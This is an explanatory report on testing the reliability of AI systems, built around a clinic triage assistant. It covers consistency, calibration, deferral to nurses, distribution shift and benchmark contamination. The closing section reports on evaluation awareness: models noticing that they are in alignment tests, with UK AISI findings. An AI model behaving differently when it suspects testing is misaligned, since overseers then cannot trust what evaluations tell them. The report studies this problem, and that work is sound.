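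Making answers repeatable does not make them more accurate. Suppose the maker of the assistant with random misses fixes the random seed and makes the arithmetic deterministic. The assistant now misses the same tenth of emergencies every time. Its consistency rises from 0.64 to 1, but it misses as many patients as before. Running it twice no longer helps, and the missed messages may have nothing in common that a nurse could learn to spot.

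Lowering the temperature can also make a model solve fewer tasks. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 when run with the simpler of two agent programs. Its score was no steadier from run to run at temperature 0.

### How much a suite's score moves

A suite's total score can be steady even when individual results aren't. If the assistant with random misses faces the same 500 emergencies twice, it will miss about 50 each time, but only about five of them both times. The totals stay close because random variation mostly averages out over 500 cases. Score stability, meaning how little the total changes when someone reruns the suite on an unchanged product, therefore needs to be measured separately.

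Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in a score into two parts. Let *M* be the number of cases, *N* the number of runs of each, and ρ the chance of success on a given case. If the cases are independent draws from those in use,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\rho)+\frac{\operatorname{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of cases in the suite, and the second comes from variation between runs. For a single run at 90% accuracy, the two terms inside the bracket always add up to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With 500 cases, the standard error is √(0.09/500), or 1.34 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.6 points, so a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from 87.4% to 92.6%.

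Both assistants have this 2.6-point margin, but for opposite reasons. The one with fixed misses gets the same score every time, and its margin is still 2.6 points after ten runs because the reruns add no information about emergencies outside the suite. For the one with random misses, ten runs cut the margin to 0.8 points. A maker who sees the same score on every rerun has measured only the second term, and can't conclude from this that the score is accurate to a fraction of a point.

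Counting reruns as new cases leads to the same mistake. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 7.3 points with the formula, and 2.5 points when they treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks.

Run-to-run variation is large enough to matter. In the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, while many published improvements are only two or three points. For the assistant with random misses, a maker who ran the 500 cases ten times and published the best score would gain about two points on average without changing the product. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the 2.2 to 6.0 range is specific to those tasks and models, so makers have to measure the spread on their own tasks and models.

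Comparing two versions is easier when both are tested on the same cases. Suppose the old version of the assistant scores 88% and the new one 90%. If each was tested on its own 500 emergencies, the margin of error on the difference is 3.9 points, so there may be no real improvement. If both were tested on the same 500, only the messages on which they differ count. If the new version catches 15 that the old one missed and misses five that the old one caught, the difference is still two points, but the margin of error falls to 1.7.

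This works badly for an inconsistent product. Two runs of the unchanged assistant with random misses would differ on about 90 of the 500 messages, with about 45 apparently fixed and 45 apparently broken. The margin goes back up to 3.7 points. Running each case more times helps, but slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

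Milletarì and Kundu tested a language model on the same tasks before and after extra training. On 100 insurance tasks, it scored 47.9% before the training and 56.5% after, with standard errors of 3.2 and 4.0 points, but the 8.6-point gain had a standard error of only 1.1 points. The success rate rose on 58 tasks and fell on 28, though only 32 of these changes were large enough to distinguish from noise. A clinic would want to know which tasks got worse before accepting the update.

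### Fifteen agents, run five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton applied their consistency score and eleven other measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The models were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, here for an airline, and checks whether the agent leaves the booking database in the right state.

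Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on every task, at temperature 0 where the model had that setting. To test whether performance holds up under changes that shouldn't matter (robustness), they reworded each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

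Outcome consistency was low. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and correcting for the five-run bias would lower these to about 0.44 and 0.84. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Their use of computing time and money also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task.

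The published scores use a corrected formula, after four outside readers spotted an error in the preprint's version. That version gave zero to any task without a unanimous result, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as three. Four successes now score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most agents scored close to 1 under faults and altered formats. Rewording lowered scores more, to between 0.76 and 0.96 on the tracker. An agent with a score of 0.84 that solves 75% of the original tasks solves 63% of the reworded ones. The drops were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different search. For the clinics, robustness to rewording matters more than consistency on identical messages, because two patients with the same symptoms hardly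 ever write the same message.

The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls end in an error that the agent has to deal with. The ratio can also hide changes, because an agent that fails ten tasks it previously passed and passes ten it previously failed still scores 1.

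Recent models broke fewer safety rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging it with other measures could hide rare but serious harm. Their sample could also miss such harm, because five runs of the 26 airline tasks they used make 130 conversations, and a violation that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 27% chance of not appearing in any of them. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, adds that nobody had established how reliably the automated judge assesses harm.

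The airline test had only 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50. Rabanser and colleagues scored the agents on both the original set and the reduced one. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents, and safety scores and the match between confidence and results improved for nearly all. Consistency and robustness did not reliably change. If a wrong answer key marks the right action as a failure five times out of five, the result is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score is not evidence that the marking is correct.

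Overall, they conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 models, so the findings don't cover models released after May.

### Is consistency worth measuring?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that because current agents are far from perfect, it matters whether they fail on the same cases every time or at random. They accept that capability alone would be enough for an agent that always succeeded, since it would also be perfectly consistent.

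The tracker's figures support the objection more than this reply suggests. The four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, are also the four most consistent. This is partly arithmetic, because an agent with accuracy *a* can't have a consistency below (2*a* − 1)². At 99.9% accuracy, that minimum is 0.996. An assistant with fixed misses would then score 1 and one with random misses 0.996, a difference too small to be useful. The clinics would still care which one they had, because a second run would correct nearly all of the random misses and none of the fixed ones. For very accurate products, rerunning the failed cases and reporting how many fail again would be more informative.

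Another objection is that variation can be useful. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic models altogether, and DeepSWE-preview did worse at temperature 0, which shows that randomness can improve results. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and say that users can reweight or drop any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but a maker who chooses the weights after seeing the results can make almost any product look good. The message assistant's maker should have little freedom to reweight or drop consistency, because the same message should get the same flag, even though variation may help the assistant reach its answer.

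### Consistently wrong

The consistency formula gives the same score whether an agent succeeds at a task nine times in ten or fails nine times in ten. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. It is consistent mostly because it keeps failing. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the model Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs of an expenses task, while Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

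Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, found a more extreme case. They took 12 points at which an agent had failed partway through a task and had three versions of GPT-5.6 try three ways of recovering, eight times each. They then checked how often the same recovery method came out best in separate runs. For one version, with a single try of each method, the runs agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen methods succeeded in only 1.4% of fresh attempts. Whenever the runs agreed, all the methods had failed and so tied for best. Choosing models and methods by agreement led to success 1.3% of the time, compared with 6.5% when choosing by average result.

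A tool that never flags anything would get a perfect consistency score and miss every emergency. A repeated test is more useful if the maker reports what share of emergencies the assistant caught on every run, on some runs and on none. Extra runs can catch many of the emergencies it caught only sometimes. Physicians should first review the ones it never caught, because running the assistant again is unlikely to find them.

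## Predictability: knowing which cases will fail

Physicians can pick out the emergencies an assistant missed in a test because they already have the right answers. Nobody has those answers once the clinics are using the assistant, but the third premise of the argument from test to use is that someone can still recognise the failures in time to act.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predicting whether a system will succeed as a separate problem from the system's own task. People, the product itself or a statistical model can make the prediction, and each kind of prediction needs different evidence. Nurses may learn which messages the assistant handles badly, and experiments in which people judge a model's answers are relevant evidence here. The assistant may attach a confidence level to each answer, which a tester can compare with the results on labelled cases. The clinics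 may also use the test score to forecast performance on a kind of message the test left out, but only results on withheld kinds of task can support that forecast.

### Always 90% sure

Suppose an assistant sorts 1,000 messages, gets 900 right and reports 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate. But its confidence scores don't help the clinics choose which 100 messages to send to a nurse.

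A second assistant also gets 900 of the 1,000 messages right, but it reports 99% confidence on 800 messages and 54% on the other 200. It is right on 792 of the first group and 108 of the second, so its calibration is perfect too. A nurse who reads only the 200 low-confidence messages will see 92 of the 100 wrong answers.

Unlike the first assistant, the second has discrimination, meaning higher confidence on cases that succeed than on cases that fail. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first assistant scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 0.90.

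To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group answers into bins by confidence. In each bin *b* they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and weight it by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *c* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

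$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a product gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both measures from 1, so higher is better in their version. The table adds a third assistant, which reports 60% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one.

| Reported confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Wrong answers a nurse would see |
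|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 20 in a random 200 |
| 99% or 54% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.058 | 92 in the doubtful 200 |
| 60% or 50% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.169 | 100 in the doubtful 100 |

The third assistant has the worst Brier score but would be the most useful to a nurse. Its maker can fix the calibration fairly easily by checking labelled cases and relabelling "60%" as "almost certainly right". Relabelling doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can't fix poor discrimination. Clinics that plan to hand doubtful messages to a nurse should therefore ask for the discrimination figure separately.

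They should also ask which cases the calibration result includes. The tool that never flags anything would be right on about 92% of the Medicaid messages, so it would be almost perfectly calibrated if it always reported 92% confidence. The more useful check covers only the messages the assistant left unflagged and counts the emergencies at each level of confidence.

### Stated confidence in current models

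The confidence percentages that language models give when asked tend to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. Confidence also fell less than accuracy as questions got harder, so the stated figure is most likely to be too high on hard cases.

Overconfidence varies a lot between models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, and all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. More confident answers were still generally more accurate, so the paper uses confidence only to sort answers into groups, then has people check a sample from each group to estimate its accuracy. The clinics could do the same with old messages.

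The most accurate model may not have the best confidence scores. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the most questions right (82.7%), but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. A human tester got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105. The tester would have scored 0.208 by reporting 70.5% confidence in every answer, so they evidently had a good idea which answers were guesses.

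Evidence on discrimination is less encouraging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's and up to 60% when it appeared as the model's own.

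Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, the customer-service test, but not on GAIA, the research test, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Calibration can improve without discrimination if a model just becomes less confident about everything. If an agent that is right on 75% of tasks lowers its reported confidence from 95% to 75% on every task, its calibration error falls from 0.20 to zero, but its discrimination stays at 0.5.

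For agents that take actions, it also matters when they report low confidence. A customer-service agent that does so at the end of a task may already have paid the refund.

### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A deferral rule accepts the confident answers and sends the rest to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe how to build and test one:

1. Run the product on labelled cases, recording each answer, its confidence and whether it was right. Split the cases at random into a development half and a held-out half.
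2. Try different confidence thresholds on the development half. For each one, find the share of cases accepted, *c*, and the share of accepted answers that are right, *a*.
3. Include the reviewers. If they get a share *h* of their cases right, the whole arrangement is right at the rate *R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.
4. Choose the threshold that reaches the target with the least review, and freeze it.
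5. Apply the frozen rule to the held-out half. It qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on *R* reaches the target.

With the assistant that reports 99% or 54%, the clinics could accept the 800 answers reported at 99%, of which 792 are right. If nurses get 90% of the other 200 right, *R* is 97.2%. With the assistant that always reports 90%, *R* stays at 90% no matter how many messages the same nurses read.

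Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The target was 76%, and they assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But Sonnet 5 had better discrimination (0.681, against 0.601 for GPT-5.4), and its rule qualified when people reviewed 29.6% of cases, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4's rule.

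A qualified rule can still accept many wrong answers. According to the published figures, about 16% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 and about 22% of those from GPT-5.4 were wrong. Raising the target to 85% would have sent more than 90% of every system's cases to review.

#### Why a rule can fail on new cases

When a maker tries many thresholds and keeps the one that only just reaches the target, chance has probably raised its result on the development cases slightly, and that advantage won't carry over to new cases. The held-out test is also stricter, because the lower bound has to reach the target, and with 375 cases the bound was typically about three points below the estimate. A rule whose true reliability is exactly 76% should qualify at most one time in twenty.

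Chatrath and colleagues therefore added a five-point safety margin, so when the target was 76%, they chose thresholds that reached 81% on the development cases. Across the targets they tried, 95% of rules qualified with the margin and 46% without it, but using the margin requires more review.

GLM-5.2 failed even with the margin. Its rule had reached at least 81% on the development cases with very little review, but on the held-out cases the estimate was 76.2% and the lower bound 72.5%. People reviewed only 10.9% of its cases, too few for even perfect reviewers to make up the difference. A margin of 7.5 points would have been enough, but would have raised the share of cases reviewed to 32%. A maker who learns this from the held-out cases has to qualify the new rule on fresh ones.

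Fifteen systems qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a person. Its confidence scores took only five different values, which left very few places to set a threshold.

The 90% accuracy figure for reviewers is the weakest part of the result. Sonnet 5's rule would still qualify if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time, but the rule for GPT-5.6-Luna qualifies only if they are right at least 89% of the time. Reviewers may well be less accurate than usual, because the rule sends them the harder cases. A clinic should measure reviewer accuracy, *h*, on the messages its nurses would receive.

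The clinics also need a much stricter target than 76%. To show that the frozen rule and the nurses together meet the 1% limit on missed emergencies, the clinics need to test them on 299 emergencies without missing any, the same requirement as for the assistant alone.

#### Setting the error budget first

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts with a budget for the share of all cases on which the system may act wrongly. Three language models debate a question for up to four rounds. After each round, the method looks up similar past debates, calculates a lower bound on how often they had reached the right answer, and acts if that bound is high enough. With a budget of 10%, the method sets aside 3 percentage points for statistical error and 2 for information lost in summarising the debate. That leaves 5 points,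 so the method acts only when the bound is at least 95%.

On the best of six test sets, the system acted on up to 84% of cases, and its accuracy on those cases reached 96%. On the hard sets, it mostly deferred. Wang and colleagues report that it used only 9 to 12% of its error budget where it did act, partly because they chose budgets on training data so that errors would use no more than a tenth, and allowed budgets of up to five times the error rate of always answering. Ordinary confidence thresholds could select answers of similar quality after tuning for each task. The method's advantage is that it fixes the rule from a declared budget before use, but its guarantee holds only if its assumptions about similar debates are right.

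### Ten answers that agree

Even when a product doesn't report a useful confidence, different answers to the same question may indicate uncertainty. Mouzouni bases a certification method on this. The tester asks each question ten times, groups identical answers and ranks them by how often they occur. The tester then counts the labelled questions for which the most frequent answer is acceptable. The "reliability level" is this count divided by one more than the total number of labelled questions.

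The levels ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The 95% lower bounds were 1.5 to 8.5 points below the levels, and the gap was widest on a programming test with only 82 labelled problems. The 96.8% figure is the least trustworthy, because GPT-4.1 marked its own TruthfulQA answers without a reference.

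Agreement between repeated runs is misleading when the most frequent answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the wrong answer will be the most frequent in about 90% of ten-run tests and almost all hundred-run tests. An assistant that fails the same cases every time gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs.

Mouzouni's figures suggest that consistent wrong answers are common. On MMLU, all ten of GPT-4.1's answers agreed on 88.6% of the test questions, but its most frequent answer was right on only 79.8%. So on at least 8.8% of the questions, all ten runs agreed on a wrong answer. A deferral rule that accepted only unanimous answers would have let through at least 44 of the 101 errors. Voting also helped little, lowering the error rate from 21.2% with one answer to 20.0% with the most frequent of twenty.

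The method also flags questions where the right answer may not be among those sampled. On three of the five tests for GPT-4.1, it flagged 72% to 90% of questions, including every question on which all ten answers agreed. That is too many for the flag to be useful in choosing which cases a nurse should read.

The reliability level is an average over questions like the labelled ones, so it indicates how often the product fails but is little help in predicting which cases will fail. A clinic would need its own labelled messages, a few hundred by Mouzouni's estimate, and would need to repeat the process after a model update.

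### What users can foresee

People tend to expect a product that handles hard cases to handle easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included addition, anagrams, and geography and science questions, and each had a difficulty score based on how often people expected an average person to fail.

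The models made more mistakes on tasks that people find difficult, but they also failed on very simple ones. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks. Users could not safely leave any range of tasks unchecked, except the easiest science questions, on which GPT-4 was almost perfect.

The newer models in that study also gave wrong answers to questions that older ones had avoided, and people checking the answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. These missed errors are also a problem for deferral rules, because a good rule sends difficult questions to reviewers.

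Those models are now old, but newer models still fail mostly by giving wrong answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) ran 18 models 58,752 times and recorded 5,823 failures. The model gave a wrong answer in 95% of these, and the provider blocked the response in only 3%. In 40% of the failed pairings of a model with a question, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which a busy reader could easily overlook.

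*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from evaluators. The message assistant only outputs a flag, so it can't mislead a nurse this way, but an assistant that explained its decisions could.

These two later studies examine the errors and whether people notice them afterwards, but not whether users can foresee them. The clinics could test this directly by asking nurses, after a month's use, how likely the assistant is to get each of 200 new messages right. They could then calculate the same calibration and discrimination scores for the nurses' predictions.

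### Forecasting from a test score

A system's average test score is a poor guide to how it will do on individual cases. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. That score doesn't help anyone estimate the model's chances on a particular easy or hard problem, and it poorly predicts results on other mathematics tests.

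Their alternative is to rate each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and to estimate a model's ability on the same scales. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, they predict that the model will fail because it has too little of that ability. They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 models. A predictor trained on the ratings outperformed predictors trained on the text of the questions, especially for tasks and tests that were not in its training data. For the clinics, the ratings might show that a test contained hardly any messages that require, say, inferring what a frightened patient has left out.

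Forecasts without such detail go wrong in recognisable ways. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts that predicted test scores from descriptions of the tests. In 32 of them, the forecaster underestimated how errors build up over several steps. (An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 60% of the time.) In another 22, the forecaster assumed that a model's general ability would carry over equally well to the new task.

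### Is a predictable product safer than a more accurate one?

Rabanser and colleagues would choose a system whose failures people can anticipate over one with fewer failures that nobody can foresee. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the weaker claim that, other things being equal, the more predictable system is preferable. Whether the stronger claim holds depends on what happens after a failure is predicted.

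Suppose one assistant misses 10% of emergencies but gives warning of a share *d* of those misses, and nurses catch a share *h* of the ones they are warned about. The patients still at risk are

$$0.10\,(1-dh)$$

A rival assistant misses 1% of emergencies without warning. The predictable assistant is safer only if *dh* is above 0.9. If it misses every emergency written in Spanish and no others, *d* is 1, and nurses who catch 95% of those emergencies reduce the miss rate to 0.5%. If nurses catch 90%, the rate Chatrath and colleagues assumed for reviewers, both assistants miss 1%. With no nurse on duty, the predictable assistant misses ten times as many emergencies as the rival, and all of the patients it misses are Spanish speakers.

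The comparison of 16 systems in *READY or Not* supports the same conclusion. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best discrimination (0.711) but was right on only 66.4% of cases, while GPT-5.5 had discrimination of 0.652 and was right on 75.7%. On the half of the cases where each was most confident, GPT-5.5 was still ahead, by 83.7% to 79.8%, so Qwen-3.7-Plus's better discrimination did not make up for a nine-point gap in overall accuracy. Sonnet 5 matched GPT-5.5 on that half because its better discrimination (0.681) made up for an overall accuracy about three points lower (72.5%).

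## Whether behaviour under test carries over to use

A failure rate, a consistency score or a deferral rule describes the assistant on the cases its maker tested. Applying any of them to the clinics' patients relies on the fourth premise of the argument from test to use, that the test cases and the assistant's behaviour during the test match what happens in use. The premise can fail if patients send a different mix of messages, the model saw the test messages during training, or it recognises a test and behaves differently.

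### When the mix of cases differs

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Neither tester made a measurement error, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program would be right 90.7% of the time on random photographs of cats and dogs taken there.

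Wiesbrock's remedy is to divide the operating conditions into classes and give each class the probability that it occurs in use. Pai's sum over single messages then becomes a sum over classes, where π is a class's share of the cases in use and *f* is the failure rate the tester measured in that class:

$$P(\text{failure in use})=\sum_k \pi_k f_k$$

A maker can apply this to tests it has already run. It sorts the old cases into the classes, works out a failure rate for each class, and weights those rates by each class's share in use instead of its share in the test.

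The number of classes grows quickly. Messages sorted by five languages, twenty kinds of complaint and four age groups fall into 400 classes, and no clinic has good figures for all of them. Wiesbrock, whose main example is driverless trains, asks the modeller only for the probability of each feature separately and for the links between features, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days, and an algorithm then calculates the combined probabilities. With this method, the clinics would have to estimate 29 shares, one for each language, kind of complaint and age group, and any links they know of.

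Ideally, the modeller splits classes until the cases in each are about equally likely to fail. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice, but considers a rough model better than none.

Suppose the maker tested the assistant on 3,000 emergency messages, and relatives wrote 30 of them (1%) on a patient's behalf. At the clinics, relatives write 5% of emergency messages.

| Written by | Tested | Missed | Miss rate | Share of test | Share in use |
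|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 2,970 | 12 | 0.4% | 99% | 95% |
| A relative | 30 | 12 | 40% | 1% | 5% |

In the test, the assistant missed 24 of 3,000 emergencies, or 0.8%, which is within the clinics' limit of 1%. With the clinics' own shares, the miss rate is 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.4%. At 80 emergencies a week, that is nearly two misses a week, compared with about two every three weeks at the test's miss rate.

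The new figure is also less certain. Reweighting raised the 95% margin from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, because most of the estimate now depends on 30 messages. Even if the assistant had flagged all 3,000 emergencies, the relatives' messages would still be compatible with a miss rate of 9.5%, and 5% of that is about 1 in 210. To claim a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for these clinics, the maker would need the assistant to flag about 120 more messages from relatives without a miss.

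Reweighting can't help with a class the maker never tested. If the test had contained no messages from relatives, there would be no failure rate to multiply by 5%.

A weighted average can still hide a dangerous class. Wiesbrock imagines a system that detects people on railway tracks. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, which just meets a limit set at that rate, although dark-skinned people face 200 times the risk that light-skinned people do. Wiesbrock concludes that the system has to meet the limit for each group separately. The clinics could likewise set a separate limit for relatives' messages.

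### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had this problem with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, included a sepsis prediction model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays at their own institution. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of those stays.

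Epic had reported discrimination (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

A difference in how common sepsis was can't by itself explain the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. Septic and non-septic patients must have been harder to tell apart in Michigan, or the scoring must have differed. The scoring did differ, because Epic had developed the model against a definition of sepsis that relied on billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The change of definition may therefore explain part of the gap, though the Michigan doctors needed warnings of sepsis rather than predictions of billing codes.

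In October 2022 the health-news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Hospitals could have run the Michigan check before switching the alarm on, since it needed only their old records. The clinics could run the same kind of check on last year's messages.

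### Tests the model has already seen

The test cases may also have been in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, was a standard measure of coding ability from August 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it.

The tasks come from public code that many AI companies use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem's wording, for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers, so for the strongest examples OpenAI used another model to check that the questions had not given too much away.

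The other reason is that many of the tests reject correct work. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, and others checked for features outside the description. Because the engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, the share for the whole suite is probably lower.

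These faults make each other worse. A capable programmer who has never seen the original repair will fail a test that requires an unmentioned name, but a model that remembers the repair can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the suite. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so memory could account for the whole rise, though it may not.

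Cases that the model remembers from training reduce the effective size of a safety test. Suppose 1,500 of the maker's 3,000 test emergencies came from a public collection, and the underlying model had trained on those cases and their labels. The assistant might flag all of them from memory, so a run with no misses is evidence from only 1,500 cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. A maker who rents the model from another company may be unable to find out how many of the cases the model has seen.

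#### Held-back cases and new ones

OpenAI recommends tests that experts write in private, such as its own GDPval. In this test of professional work, specialists write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

Much of the work of building a test suite is checking the cases. For SWE-bench Verified, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and many flawed tasks still got through. If the suite is private, outsiders can't help find the remaining errors. Secrecy also protects the suite less with each use, because every run sends the cases to whoever operates the model, and a maker who adjusts the product after each score gradually fits it to the hidden cases without reading them. The clinics could keep a private set of old messages, but they should use it sparingly and keep the individual results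 to themselves.

Messages that patients sent after the model's training ended are better evidence, because they can't have been in its training data and the proportion of each kind of message matches actual use. But they build up slowly, and physicians have to label them.

Generating cases is quicker. Wiesbrock suggests drawing classes at random from the model of operating conditions and turning each into a simulated case. This would be an easy way to get more messages from relatives, but it would add a new doubt, because a frightened daughter's message written by a language model may be tidier than a real one. The maker can check for this by comparing the miss rates on real and generated messages of the same class.

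Switching to another public suite helps for a while. OpenAI moved to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder signs of memorised tasks, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Companies may well eventually train on those tasks too.

### When the model recognises a test

A model can behave differently under test than in use because it recognises the test, even when the test cases are new and representative. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is a serious concern for agents built on language models, though hardly one for the simple word-frequency classifier in the Medicaid study. These agents reason at length about their situation and can pick up clues that they are being tested, such as messages from supposed colleagues that read as if another language model wrote them.

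Testers can check whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes as it works, or by asking it afterwards what the task was for. At the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They gave models simulated cybersecurity exercises that actually tested alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. In its written reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

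More recent Anthropic models mention much more often that they might be being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

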